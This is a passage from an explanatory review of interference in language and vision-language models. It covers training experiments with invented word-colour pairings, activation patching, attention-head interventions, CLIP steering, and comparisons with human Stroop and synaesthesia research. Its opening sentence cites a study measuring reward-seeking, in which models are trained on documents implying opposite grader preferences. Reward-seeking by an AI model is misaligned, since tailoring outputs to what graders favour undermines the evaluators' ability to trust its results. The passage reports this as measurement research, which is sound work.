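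*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used similar logic. It trained two copies of a model on matched documents that implied opposite grader preferences, then compared how the copies behaved. Because the difference was in the training, the prompts did not have to mention those preferences. In the colour test, both copies can likewise receive the same picture and question.

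### Teaching the pairings and varying the dose

Each pairing needs many differently worded training sentences. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that models don't reliably recall a fact after seeing it only in one repeated template. Some sentences should put the word first and others the colour, as Tong and colleagues did with people and facts. Before testing for interference, the researcher should ask what colour a dax is, using a wording absent from the training. If copy A doesn't prefer "red", a lack of interference would show only that the training had failed.

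The dose is the number of training sentences that contain the pairing. For example, the researcher could write 100 sentences about daxes, of which 0, 5, 20 or 80 give their colour and the rest describe their size or price. This keeps the amount of training and the number of mentions of "dax" the same at every dose. The colours also need to appear equally often at every dose, which the researcher can arrange by using them in sentences about other objects. Training for each dose should start from the original model. Interference should be close to zero when no sentences contain the pairing and grow with the dose, although it may level off. Low doses are worth including because showing a text three times was enough to produce a clear pattern in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

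### Controls for the effects of extra training

Comparing the two copies shows whether the pairing matters, but not how either copy differs from a model that learned no pairing. The original model can serve as a baseline, but a third copy trained with "dax" and "wug" appearing equally often with every colour is better, because it receives the same kind of training without learning a particular pairing.

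*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses a related control. It compares two copies of a model, one trained on biographies that include contradictory facts about 1,000 fictional people, and the other on the same biographies with one side of each contradiction removed. But removing text also reduces the amount of training, so in the colour test it would be better to replace the pairing sentences with neutral ones of the same length.

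Extra training can also damage a model's general abilities. If both copies became worse at following the instruction to name the ink, any word might interfere more than before. The interference would still swap between the copies, so the pairings would still determine its direction, but the damage could make it larger. To check for this, the researcher can measure how well each copy predicts ordinary text, as Sun and colleagues did with Wikipedia, and test ink naming with neutral words such as TABLE. The researcher can also measure interference from an old association, such as LEMON with yellow, before and after training. If that interference grows, the model has probably become worse at ignoring words in general.

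The researcher also needs to train several copies of the model on each set of pairings, using a different random seed for each copy. Testing two copies on a thousand pictures still gives results from only two training runs. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, the slope of the dose effect in Llama ranged from 0.020 to 0.099 across seeds, even though the people, facts and doses were the same.

A successful swap would show that an association learned in training can cause interference. It would not prove that "hospital" interferes with a new definition of "doctor" for the same reason, because the model learned the link between those words much earlier and from far more text. A researcher could test this existing link by trying to weaken it, training one copy of the model on stories in which doctors work on ships and another on equally long stories about doctors that mention no workplace. If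 the preference for "hospital" after "doctor" and the interference from "hospital" both fell further in the first copy, while other associations stayed the same, the original link probably caused the interference.

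## Intervening on activations during interference

Researchers change a model's activations while it processes a conflict prompt to find which activations carry the interference effect from the prompt to the answer. Training experiments can show that an association causes interference, but they don't identify these activations.

### Patching a conflict prompt

Take Wang's item that defines "small" as "big", with "tiny" as the distractor and "class" as a neutral word. Activation patching then takes four steps:

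1. Run the neutral prompt, save its activations and record the margin of "big" over "tiny".
2. Run the conflict prompt and record its margin.
3. Run the conflict prompt again, but at a chosen layer and token position, overwrite the activations with those from the neutral run.
4. Let the model finish its calculation and record the new margin.

The usual score is called *recovery*:

R = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

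Suppose the neutral margin is 9 nats, the conflict margin is 5 and the patched margin is 8. Then R = (8 − 5) / (9 − 5) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the lost margin. A score of 0 means the patch made no difference, and a score of 1 means it restored the whole neutral margin. The score can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots the neutral margin, or fall below 0 if it makes the interference worse.

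Recovery is also the share of the total effect that passes through the patched activations:

total effect = conflict margin − neutral margin = 5 − 9 = −4

mediated effect = conflict margin − patched margin = 5 − 8 = −3

remaining effect = patched margin − neutral margin = 8 − 9 = −1

The mediated and remaining effects are the indirect and direct effects that Imai and colleagues defined.

Recovery is unreliable when the neutral and conflict margins are close, because it is measured relative to the gap between them. If the gap is only 0.05 nats, a patch that adds 0.1 nats gets a score of 2. It is best to leave out items with very small gaps and to report the change in nats as well.

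### Restoring, removing and steering

A researcher can also patch in the other direction, copying activations from the conflict run into the neutral one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that this tests whether the original neutral activations were *necessary* to maintain normal behaviour, whereas copying neutral activations into the conflict run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore it.

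The two directions of patching can give different results. Suppose that two components respond to the word "small", and that either can cause the full 4-nat drop. Restoring just one of them has no effect, because the other still causes the drop, so R = 0. But copying the conflict activations of just one into the neutral prompt lowers the margin by the full 4 nats. If the drop needed both components, restoring one would remove the whole drop, and copying one would have no effect. A researcher who patched one component in only one direction could therefore miss its role completely.

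Removing a component, usually by setting its output to zero, tests how the model performs without it. This needs no matched prompt, but the component may never have output zero in training. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of work, warns that these activations are unnatural by construction. A drop in accuracy may therefore mean only that the later layers received input they could not handle.

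In *steering*, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the model's activations or scales a component up or down. If this changes the answer, that direction or component can affect the answer, but the model might not normally use it to produce that answer.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that conclusions about the same model could depend on how the output was measured and how the second prompt was created.

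### Three positions in the redefinition prompt

Wang patched activations in five models with 1 to 2 billion weights, using antonym prompts in the game-rule format. Each item had to show positive interference in the model being tested, and its familiar word, target and distractor each had to be a single token. This left 32 items for each model except Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which had 14.

The patches covered three positions: the word being defined ("small"), the target in the definition ("big") and the word in the question ("small" again). Only the second contains the same word in both prompts. Its activations still differ, because before "big" the model has read "small" in one prompt and "class" in the other.

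Patching all three positions restored nearly all of the lost margin:

| Model | All three positions | Best two positions | All three, with the target's activations from another item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.99 | 0.89 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.59 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 0.69 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 1.04 | 0.68 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 1.06 | 0.87 | −1.14 |

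The best pair of positions to patch was always the two occurrences of the familiar word. Patching only one of them could be worse than patching neither. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, recovery was −2.46 for the word being defined and −2.35 for the word in the question, but +0.89 for both together. This is probably because patching one alone leaves the model with activations for a definition of "class" and a question about "small", or the reverse. A researcher who tested each position separately might have concluded that neither carried the interference.

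Wang chose the layer for each model by finding where the three-position patch worked best. This favours that patch over the pairs, so Wang also repeatedly chose the layer on some items and tested it on others. The three-position patch kept an average advantage of 0.11 to 0.39 over the best pair, but the intervals included zero in the two instruction-tuned models.

### Why lowering the distractor is not enough

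The last column of the table comes from a control experiment. Wang patched the two familiar-word positions as before, but took the activations for the target position from a different item, called the *donor*. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model. When all three activations came from another item, average recovery was negative, between −0.58 and −4.16.

The separate scores for the target and the distractor show how the donor patches failed. The table gives the change in each word's logit compared with the unpatched conflict prompt:

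| Model | Same item: target | Same item: distractor | Same item: margin | Donor: target | Donor: distractor | Donor: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.4 | −3.1 | +1.7 | −12.8 | −5.3 | −7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −7.0 | −11.1 | +4.1 | −16.5 | −13.7 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.2 | −3.7 | +3.9 | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | −1.8 | −5.6 | +3.8 | −16.9 | −8.0 | −8.9 |
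| OLMo-1B | −1.4 | −3.4 | +2.0 | −7.7 | −5.5 | −2.2 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the same-item patch raised the target by 0.2 nats and lowered the distractor by 3.7, so the margin rose by 3.9. The donor patch lowered the distractor by 6.0 nats, but it lowered the target by 8.0, so the margin fell by 2.0.

In every model, the donor patch reduced the distractor's logit more than the successful patch did. A researcher who measured only the distractor would have judged the donor patch the better remedy for interference, although it left the target further behind.

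A word's logit can fall a lot without the word becoming less probable, because subtracting the same number from every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the successful patch lowered both words' logits by at least 7 nats, but part of this may be a general shift that affected other words too. Log-probabilities would show how much less probable each answer became.

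### What Wang's patches leave open

The donor items usually had a different target. If the donor prompt defined a word as "cold", its activations at the target position would represent "cold". Patching them into the "small" prompt might make the model process the definition as "small means cold", which would lower the probability of "big".

The results for the best pairs support this explanation. Those patches left the target position unchanged from the conflict prompt, and recovery was still 0.59 to 0.89. Recovery became negative only with the donor's activations, so they seem to have added wrong information. Wang acknowledges that separating the target's identity from its link to the defined word would require a donor with the same target. For example, the activations at "big" could come from a prompt that defines "hot" as "big". If recovery stayed near 1, the position would only need to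 represent "big". If recovery fell, the activations would also need to contain information about which word "big" defines.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a complementary control in which the donor prompt follows the same rule but contains different words. Any recovery that remains must come from information that does not depend on the particular words. To check that the effect is specific to the proposed circuit, the paper also patches the same number of randomly chosen components outside it.

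Patches near the input are also hard to interpret, because they almost put the neutral word back into the prompt. In three of Wang's five models, the best layer for the three-position patch was layer 2 or 3. When Wang let each combination of positions use its own best layer, patching just the pair of familiar-word positions could also give high recovery near the input. The results for Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at layer 15 are more informative. Many earlier layers could have moved information about "small" to other positions by then, but patching these three still restored nearly the whole margin.

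Wang also patched only antonyms, the one family in which prior strength did not reliably predict interference. The experiment therefore shows which activations can restore the margin in these items, but not why stronger associations cause more interference in the other families. The patch also replaces everything the activations represent about "small", including its spelling and grammar, so its success doesn't prove that the link between "small" and "tiny" was responsible.

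### Conflicts between code and its description

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, patched more positions in larger models. They wrote 45 sets of short Python programs in which a comment or name either agreed with the code or contradicted it. In one example, the code output "True", but the word "odd" in place of "even" suggested "False". Four models with 7 to 8 billion weights predicted each program's output. Conflict lowered their accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers matched the misleading description.

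The programs in each pair had the same number of tokens, so Abdelsalam and colleagues could patch every position from the first difference onwards, at every layer and in both directions. They found three groups of positions with high recovery:

| Position | Typical layer of highest recovery | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
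| The last token of the prompt | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The results in the first and last rows would be expected in almost any model. Patching the changed word at layer 2 nearly replaces the input, and patching the last token near the final layer nearly replaces the output, because the model calculates its next token from the activations there. The middle row is more informative about how the model processes the conflict. In the "odd" example, the in-between token was the 0 in the code's test for even numbers, which suggests that the model had combined the misleading word with the part of the code it described.

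The median of 0.52 probably overstates how much these tokens usually matter. Abdelsalam and colleagues included a token only if its recovery reached 0.3, and used its best result across all layers. Half of the runs had at most one such token. The researchers also left out runs in which the two margins differed by less than 0.1, to avoid inflated scores.

When the models wrote tests for the programs instead, the information also appeared in the tests. A model would write the start of a test, such as a call to the function with the input 4, and then the expected output. Patching tokens the model had already written could change the output it wrote next. Interference in a long answer can therefore pass through the model's own earlier words. This may also happen when a model names the colours in a long list.

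These experiments give less direct evidence about learned associations than Wang's, because both sides of the conflict were in the prompt and a model needs its training to understand both the word "odd" and the code. The experiments also included only programs on which at least one of the four models had made the expected error, so the accuracy figures do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary code.

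### Attention heads that favour one answer

Patching a whole position does not show which parts of the model wrote the information there. Some researchers have therefore studied *attention heads*, the parts of each layer that move information between positions.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Pythia-1.4b gave the memorised answer ("Warsaw") in 43 percent of cases and the answer in the prompt ("London") in 26 percent. To find the attention heads responsible, Yu and colleagues calculated how much each of the model's 384 heads added directly to the logits of the two cities.

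Multiplying the output of one head that favoured memorised answers by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 86.2 percent and reduced the share of memorised answers to 4 percent. A multiplier of 0 would have removed the head's output, but −0.7 reversed its direction. The result therefore shows that this head can control the answer, but not that the memorised answer depends on it in an unmodified model.

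Making the model prefer memorised answers was harder. Amplifying the same head raised their share to only about 50 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model, which may store the facts, would also have to change.

Before the intervention, memorised answers were more common for countries that appeared more often in the training text. This relation disappeared afterwards. The head may carry the effect of frequency, but only 4 percent of memorised answers were left, so frequency could have made little difference anyway.

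The head may also be more specialised than the name "memory head" implies, because its weights mainly promoted geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to a broader set of facts, such as which company developed a product, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more that were neither. A change that reduces interference for capitals may therefore not help with "doctor" and "hospital".

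### Suppressing the answer in the prompt

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". If following the prompt counts as correct, "Google" is the target and the memorised "Apple" is the distractor. GPT-2 small favoured the distractor in only 4 percent of cases.

Two attention heads in the model's last layers gave the distractor, "Apple", most of its advantage. They attended to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the logit of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by 5, the distractor won in 50 percent of cases. Removing the heads reduced its share from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. The steering and removal results agree, which makes it more likely that the heads affect the competition in ordinary runs.

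This is another reason to measure the target and the distractor separately. A model can give a memorised answer because it suppresses the answer in the prompt, even if support for the memorised answer doesn't increase.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B but found much weaker effects in Llama 3.1 8B, where changing the most influential heads raised the share of memorised answers only from 15 to 22 percent. The larger model may distribute the computation across more heads, or the method may have failed to find the right ones.

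They also found that more than half of the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and that many of the product names contained the company, as in "Nintendo DS Lite" and "Honda Aviator". A model can answer "Nintendo" by copying it from the product name instead of recalling a fact, so these prompts may only test which of two words the model copies. In GPT-2 small, the intervention made memorised answers more common than answers from the prompt for vehicles, electronics and internet topics, but in the other categories the model still usually gave the answer from the prompt.

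Rephrasing the prompt worked about as well as changing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues asked "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence, memorised answers in GPT-2 small rose from about 5 to 50 percent without any intervention. Adding the intervention seemed to raise them to 94 percent, but this figure excludes prompts where the model named neither of the two companies. Across all 4,329 prompts, the model gave the memorised answer to 2,751, or 64 percent, after the intervention. Much of the apparent improvement came from prompts on which the model stopped giving either expected answer.

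### When the role of a head depends on the others

These studies assume that a head has a fairly stable role. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Causal Head Gating* by giving every head in a model a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the gates to make the correct text more probable.

Many heads make no difference to a task, so their gates could end up at any value. Nam and colleagues therefore adjusted the gates twice, once with a slight pressure to keep heads on and once with a slight pressure to turn them off. They called a head *facilitating* if it stayed on both times, *interfering* if it stayed off both times, and *irrelevant* if it was on the first time and off the second. Here "interfering" means only that the head makes the task harder, whatever the reason.

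They repeated this ten times with different random seeds on four Llama 3 models. In the 3-billion-weight instruction-tuned model, 72.8 percent of heads were facilitating for a set of grammar tasks in at least one run, but only 0.7 percent were facilitating in all ten. Heads were more consistent in mathematics, where 18.3 percent were facilitating in every run. Apparently several different groups of heads can do the same task, and whether a particular head matters depends on which others are active.

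Removal experiments are hard to interpret when heads can replace one another. Removing a head may change little because others compensate, as with the duplicate components that Kadem and Zheng discuss. A head can also seem essential only because the researcher has already turned off the heads that could replace it. Removing heads both individually and in groups can reveal some of these cases.

Nam and colleagues also developed a version that looks for heads needed in one kind of prompt but not in another. They adjusted one set of gates so that a model could no longer work out a task from examples but could still follow written instructions for it, and another set to do the reverse. They tested both sets on a held-out task, turning singular words into plurals. The gates meant to disable instruction following cut accuracy with instructions from 98 to 0 percent, but accuracy with examples only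 from 98 to 92 percent. The gates meant to disable learning from examples were less selective, cutting accuracy with examples to 0 percent but also accuracy with instructions to 21 percent.

The same idea could work for interference. A researcher could look for gates that raise the margin on conflict prompts but leave it unchanged on neutral ones, then test those gates on new words. The neutral prompts help rule out gates that simply make the model better at following definitions in general.

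### Steering words and colours in CLIP

Teker and colleagues tried steering in CLIP, the model that usually chose the written word when asked about the ink. CLIP converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and scores how closely they point in the same direction. To change a concept such as red into blue, Teker and colleagues averaged the embeddings of images with each concept, keeping only the numbers that varied little between those images. They then edited the image's embedding:

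new embedding = old embedding − average for red + average for blue

An edit succeeded if the new embedding matched the caption for blue better than the caption for red. Changing the written word succeeded for 100 percent of pairs, as did changing both the word and the ink colour. Changing only the ink colour succeeded for 36.67 percent.

Teker and colleagues attribute the difference to how CLIP represents the two features. The word directions had an average length of 6.36, compared with 2.99 for ink. The ink directions were also very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79, where 1 means identical directions. Swapping one ink colour for another therefore changed the embedding less than swapping one word for another. In a separate test, adding different words to coloured images moved their embeddings apart more than adding different colours to grey words did.

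These results fit the idea that words dominate CLIP's embeddings, but the low success rate for ink may also come from the method. The images used for each ink colour contained different words, which strongly affect the embedding. Averaging over them may give a poor estimate of the colour, and the filter may discard numbers that represent both colour and word. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that, if CLIP spreads colour information widely, their method probably underestimates how well ink can be steered. Their appendix describes using only congruent images, but then every red image would also contain the word RED, so averaging could not separate colour from word.

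CLIP can name the ink colour of most pseudowords, which also suggests that its embeddings contain usable colour information. It computes those answers from the same kind of embedding that the steering experiment edited.

A failed edit cannot prove that ink color is impossible to steer, because some edit always works. Let E be the image embedding, and let B and R be the embeddings of the captions for blue and red ink, scaled to the same length. CLIP prefers blue if E · (B − R) is positive, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Replacing E with E + k(B − R) adds k times the squared length of B − R to this total. A large enough k therefore makes CLIP prefer blue for any image and any two captions with different embeddings. The figure of 36.67 percent applies only to the directions that Teker and colleagues found, and other directions could do better.

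By the same algebra, adding B − R would work even if no real image ever changed CLIP's embedding in that direction, so a successful edit is not evidence that real images do. The embedding is also the last step before CLIP compares the image with the captions, so editing it does not show how earlier layers made the word so influential.

The success criterion also fails to compare the image's scores before and after the edit. For an image of BLUE in red ink, CLIP often scores the caption for blue ink higher even before the edit, so an edit from red to blue could count as a success even if it had no effect. For other images, the edit could move the score a long way towards blue and still count as a failure. Reporting the change in E · (B − R) would solve both problems.

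A fairer comparison would calculate the ink directions from images with no colour words, such as rows of coloured Xs, and the word directions from words in grey. The researcher could then scale both kinds of edit to the same length and test them on new images. If ink edits still changed the scores much less, the difference would be more likely to come from CLIP itself.

### Combining patching with a trained association

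None of these interventions changed an association in the weights. A researcher could combine the two methods by patching models that differ in a known association.

Suppose one copy of a model is trained on text that teaches it that daxes are found in hospitals. A control copy reads the same number of sentences about daxes, but they mention many places equally often. Both copies also read about wugs, which appear with many places. The conflict prompt defines "dax" as "forest" and the neutral prompt defines "wug" as "forest", with "hospital" as the distractor in both. In each copy, the researcher then patches the activations for "wug" from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt, at the same layer and positions.

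If the patch raised the margin by 1.8 nats in the first copy and 0.2 in the control, the 1.6-nat difference would be evidence that the trained link acts through those activations. The comparison should be in nats because the control copy may have almost no interference to recover, which would make R meaningless. If the patch raised the margin equally in both copies, that would suggest "wug" was easier to redefine for some other reason.

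## How far the comparison with human perception holds

Training and patching experiments can show that a learned association interferes with a model's answers. This interference alone doesn't show that the model resembles a person. The resemblance depends on whether we compare the logic of the experiment, the pattern of results, or the mechanism that produces them.

The logic of these tests carries over well from people to models, because the same kind of controlled comparison works for both. A shared pattern of results would mean more than shared logic, because models and people would have to make errors in the same conditions and in similar proportions. A shared mechanism is the hardest to establish, since different processes can produce the same errors. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* argues that even in people, reaction times and error rates are poorly suited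 to identifying what causes the interference.

### What a text version changes

Turning a psychological test into a prompt can remove what makes the test hard for people. When a text label replaces the ink colour in a Stroop test, the model reads both the word and the colour. It may still give the wrong one, but the error cannot be explained by more practice at reading than at naming colours, as it can in people.

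The prompt also stays visible, so the model can look back at material that a person would have to remember. In the 13 tests that Hou and colleagues adapted, models correctly repeated lists of nine digits 75.0 percent of the time, compared with 32.7 percent for people. But models correctly repeated three digits backwards only 61.1 percent of the time, compared with 96.1 percent for people. In another test, people recalled 7.2 of 16 words after the first presentation and improved with each repetition, while models gave 13.5 words the first time and did not improve. These scores measure how well a model can find and rearrange text rather than how much it can remember.

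The text versions also have no time limit. In a *go/no-go task*, people press a key for one colour and must not press it for another. People pressed by mistake on 21.4 percent of the no-go trials, while the nine largest models never did. Time pressure probably caused some of the human errors. Counting reasoning tokens does not replace this pressure, because a model can usually write as many as it needs.

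Hou and colleagues acknowledge that no people took the text versions, so a difference in scores between people and models could come from the new format. Researchers could address this by giving people the same text, leaving it on the screen and letting them take their time. Any differences that remained would be much better evidence about how people and models differ.

### The same effect with different errors

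The *n*-back results from the same study show why an effect's direction is not enough to compare models with people. Some of the non-matching letters in its 2-back task are *lures*, which match a recent letter, such as the one three steps earlier, but not the one two steps earlier. People wrongly answer "match" to lures more often than to other non-matching letters, and so did the models.

The rest of the results look very different:

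| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| "Match" answers to ordinary non-matching letters | 32.8% | 7.1% |
| "Match" answers to true matches minus those to lures | 4.8 points | 36.7 points |

People mostly rejected ordinary letters and could usually tell a true match from a lure. The models accepted about a third of the ordinary letters and answered "match" almost as often to lures as to true matches. A lure effect in people suggests that they remember the letter but confuse its position. Confusion about position cannot explain why the models accepted so many ordinary letters, especially when the whole sequence was in the prompt.

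Sixteen of the 54 models gave nearly the same answer every time, but excluding them reduced the gap in false alarms only from 25.7 to 23.8 percentage points. Among the nine largest models, the gap was 35.1 points, with a very wide interval (9.5 to 64.4). Only the three models that reasoned before answering separated true matches from lures better than people did.

Reporting the rate of "match" answers for each type of letter can reveal differences between models and people that the lure effect alone would hide. Suppose that lures raise this rate from 7 to 17 percent in people and from 33 to 43 percent in a model. The effect is 10 percentage points in both cases, but the people are usually right, while the model often seems to be guessing or doing another task. A researcher who reported only the lure effect could conclude that models and people make the same mistake.

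### Interference without an experience of colour

Human evidence also shows that interference alone can establish little about perception. In *grapheme–colour synaesthesia*, letters or digits cause an experience of colour. The colours differ from person to person but stay stable over time. Around 1 percent of people have this form of synaesthesia, according to *Gray Bananas and a Red Letter A* (Weiss, Greenlee and Volberg, 2018).

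In the synaesthetic version of the Stroop test, a person names the ink colour of a letter printed either in the colour it evokes for them or in a different one. Someone for whom A is red is slower to name the ink of a blue A. The delay may arise because the person sees red as well as blue, but *Synaesthetic colours do not camouflage form in visual search* points out that it could also come from a conflict between two meanings or two responses, without any perception of red.

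Training studies support this objection. *Acquiring synaesthesia* describes an experiment published by Meier and Rothen in 2009, in which 20 people without synaesthesia learned to link A with red, B with green, C with yellow and D with blue. For 480 trials a day over seven days, they pressed one key if a letter appeared in the correct colour and another if it did not. After this training, they too showed the effect on a synaesthetic Stroop test, according to *Training, hypnosis, and drugs*. In a second test, a conditioned bodily reaction did not carry over between a letter and its colour, though it can in synaesthetes.

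*Neurophenomenology of induced and natural synaesthesia* concludes that most studies of this kind of training failed to produce reports of seeing colours, although interference was common. *Pseudo-Synesthesia through Reading Books with Colored Letters* recounts a comparison between a synaesthete and a person who had learned number–colour pairs very thoroughly. They performed alike, but only the synaesthete reported seeing colours, and the two people's brain activity differed on some tasks. The brain results are only suggestive because the comparison involved so few people.

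Interference therefore occurs with or without an experience of colour. When MacLeod and Dunbar taught people colour names for shapes, interference was evidence that they had linked the two. It likewise supports the claim that a person has linked a letter with a colour, but it does not show what the person experiences.

However, the training results do not prove that synaesthesia has a separate mechanism. *Back to the future* argues that the experience may depend on how strongly a letter activates the perception of a colour, and that laboratory training may be too weak to produce it. Meier and Rothen's participants practised for about ten minutes a day, little more than an hour in total, while a synaesthete may have had the same pairings for decades.

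### Confounds in the synaesthetic test

The link between a letter and a colour may come from spelling rather than from the association the researcher means to test. Zelazny (2023), in *Methods for Assessing Color Associations in Grapheme-Color Synesthesia and Shape-Color Correspondence*, found that spelling cues could produce the usual effect in people without synaesthesia. For example, B may make it easier to say "blue" because the word starts with B. This cannot explain Meier and Rothen's result, because none of the colour names they used begins with its paired letter, but it could affect a test that uses whatever colours a person reports.

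Researchers sometimes reverse the task and ask people to ignore the ink and name the colour they associate with the letter. Zelazny found that this version could produce interference without any synaesthetic experience, and even when the pairings in the test clashed with the person's own synaesthetic colours. The reversed task may mainly measure how easily people can retrieve one colour name while looking at another colour.

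A language model can also respond to spelling cues, as CLIP seemed to do when it answered "green" for GRIV. So in a test with letters or invented words, the researcher should avoid pairs that share their first letters, or swap the pairings between copies of the model so that spelling favours neither copy.

Researchers also disagree about where synaesthetic colours come from. One theory that Weiss and colleagues review attributes them to unusual connections between brain areas that process letter shapes and colours. Another treats the colour as part of what the person knows about the letter, much as most people know that bananas are yellow. The same printed shape can have one colour when a person reads it as "5" and another when they read it as "S", which supports the second theory. Since the mechanism is uncertain even in people who report seeing colours, a similar error rate in a model can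 hardly show what mechanism produced it.

### What pupil measurements add

Pupil size is more direct evidence than naming speed. Pupils narrow in bright light and widen in the dark, and they also respond to imagined brightness. If synaesthetes really experience colours, their pupils should be smaller after a grey digit that looks pale yellow to them than after one that looks dark blue.

Researchers have tested this with 16 synaesthetes and 32 other people. Each person looked at grey digits one at a time, for four seconds each. The synaesthetes and half of the others then chose the colour that best matched each digit. The synaesthetes' pupils were smaller after digits they matched with lighter colours, and the effect was stronger for digits they had rated as closely linked to a colour. Lightness had no reliable effect on pupil size in the other people who chose colours.

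Timing and effort also suggested that the synaesthetes weren't imagining the colours on purpose. Their pupils began to respond to real coloured discs after about 330 milliseconds and to synaesthetic colours after about 870. If the pupil takes equally long to react in both cases, the synaesthetic colour must have appeared within about 540 milliseconds, including the time to recognise the digit, which is probably too fast for deliberate imagery. Pupils also widen with mental effort, and they widened faster in the non-synaesthetes who had to choose a colour than in the synaesthetes.

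These results are better evidence of a perceptual process than interference is, because a conflict between two colour names would not normally make pupils follow the lightness of one of them. But the synaesthetes also had much stronger and more consistent associations than the other group. The results lack a comparison with people who have learned equally strong pairings but report no colours. If those people showed as much Stroop interference as synaesthetes but no pupil response to lightness, association strength would be a poor explanation for the difference.

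A researcher could look for a loose equivalent of the pupil response in a vision-language model by testing whether the word LEMON in grey letters changes the model's activations in the same direction as yellow ink does. If it does, the model represents the word and the colour in partly the same way. This would not be evidence that the model experiences the colour. The pupil response is informative about experience in people because it matches what they report seeing. A model's reports don't provide the same support, because it can learn to describe colours from text written by people.

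### Colour associations in people and GPT models

Asking for an association directly is simpler than measuring interference. In *Statistical or Embodied?* (Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2025), people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose colours for words with no obvious colour, including school subjects, numbers and invented words. According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), more than 500 men with normal colour vision and over 150 colour-blind men took part in the study, and the model answered each question more than 100 times.

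For a typical word, 20 to 40 percent of the men in each group chose the same colour from a list of twelve, compared with about 8 percent expected by chance. GPT-3.5 was also consistent. Both people and the model most often chose blue for "math", but for the invented word "gricker" people chose grey and the model chose green. Overall, the colour-blind men's answers were closer to the other men's than to the model's.

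In AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that colour-blind people would resemble GPT-3.5 more closely if they had learned about colour only from language. He concludes that they also draw on experience, including emotions, sounds and the colours or shades they can see. That is plausible, but colour-blind men and men with typical colour vision also share a culture, and GPT-3.5 is only one example of a system that learns from text. A difference between people and GPT-3.5 therefore does not show that language lacks the information the model missed.

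The model's consistency also differs from agreement among people, who have each learned their associations separately. Asking one model the same question 100 times mostly measures how much its answers vary. A closer comparison would use many models trained on different text. Spelling could explain both answers for "gricker", since "grey" and "green" also start with "gr".

GPT-3.5 had more trouble when asked for the colour opposite to a word. For "math", people most often chose pink and the model chose purple. Guilbeault told Stanford that the model's answers were "often nonsensical", but disagreement with people isn't enough to show this, because pink is not an obvious opposite of blue either. The model also often failed to explain unfamiliar metaphors coherently, which is better evidence. The Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds* gives the example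 "It was a very pink party". Painters explained these metaphors with the richest references to what colours look like.

A later model matched people's associations much better. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly it associated each of 71 colours with words such as "carrot", "justice" and "speed". The prompt identified the colours only by their web colour codes. GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with the average ratings people had given coloured patches.

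Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that web data contain enough information to learn these associations. Colour codes on web pages often appear near text about what the page shows, so a model can connect words with precise shades as well as colour names. The study does not directly contradict the earlier one, which used an older model, invented words and a single choice from twelve colours. A model's ratings of 71 colours can correlate strongly with people's ratings even if the model and people disagree about which colour fits best.

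Guilbeault describes the associations in both people and GPT-3.5 as a kind of synaesthesia. The pupil experiment is a reason to avoid that word. Its non-synaesthetes also chose colours for digits when asked, but their pupils did not reliably follow the lightness of those colours. Naming a colour for "three" when asked shows that a person or model has an association, but not that the colour comes to mind unprompted or that anyone sees it. An interference test could check whether the colour comes to mind unprompted.

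### Do long lists reveal a lack of executive control?

Patel, Wang and Fan argue that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped naming ink colours on long lists because transformers lack executive control. According to TechRadar's report on their paper, people stay about 95 percent accurate in tests that last up to an hour. The models could read the words and name the colours of strings of X, so the difficulty seems to lie in handling the conflict between the word and its ink colour.

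Patel told Dolan that a transformer's attention can impose only a "soft constraint" on reading, by giving the word less weight. Executive control would impose a hard constraint, by suppressing the word throughout the task. According to the study's abstract, in Neuroscience News, the models also failed to increase control as interference grew.

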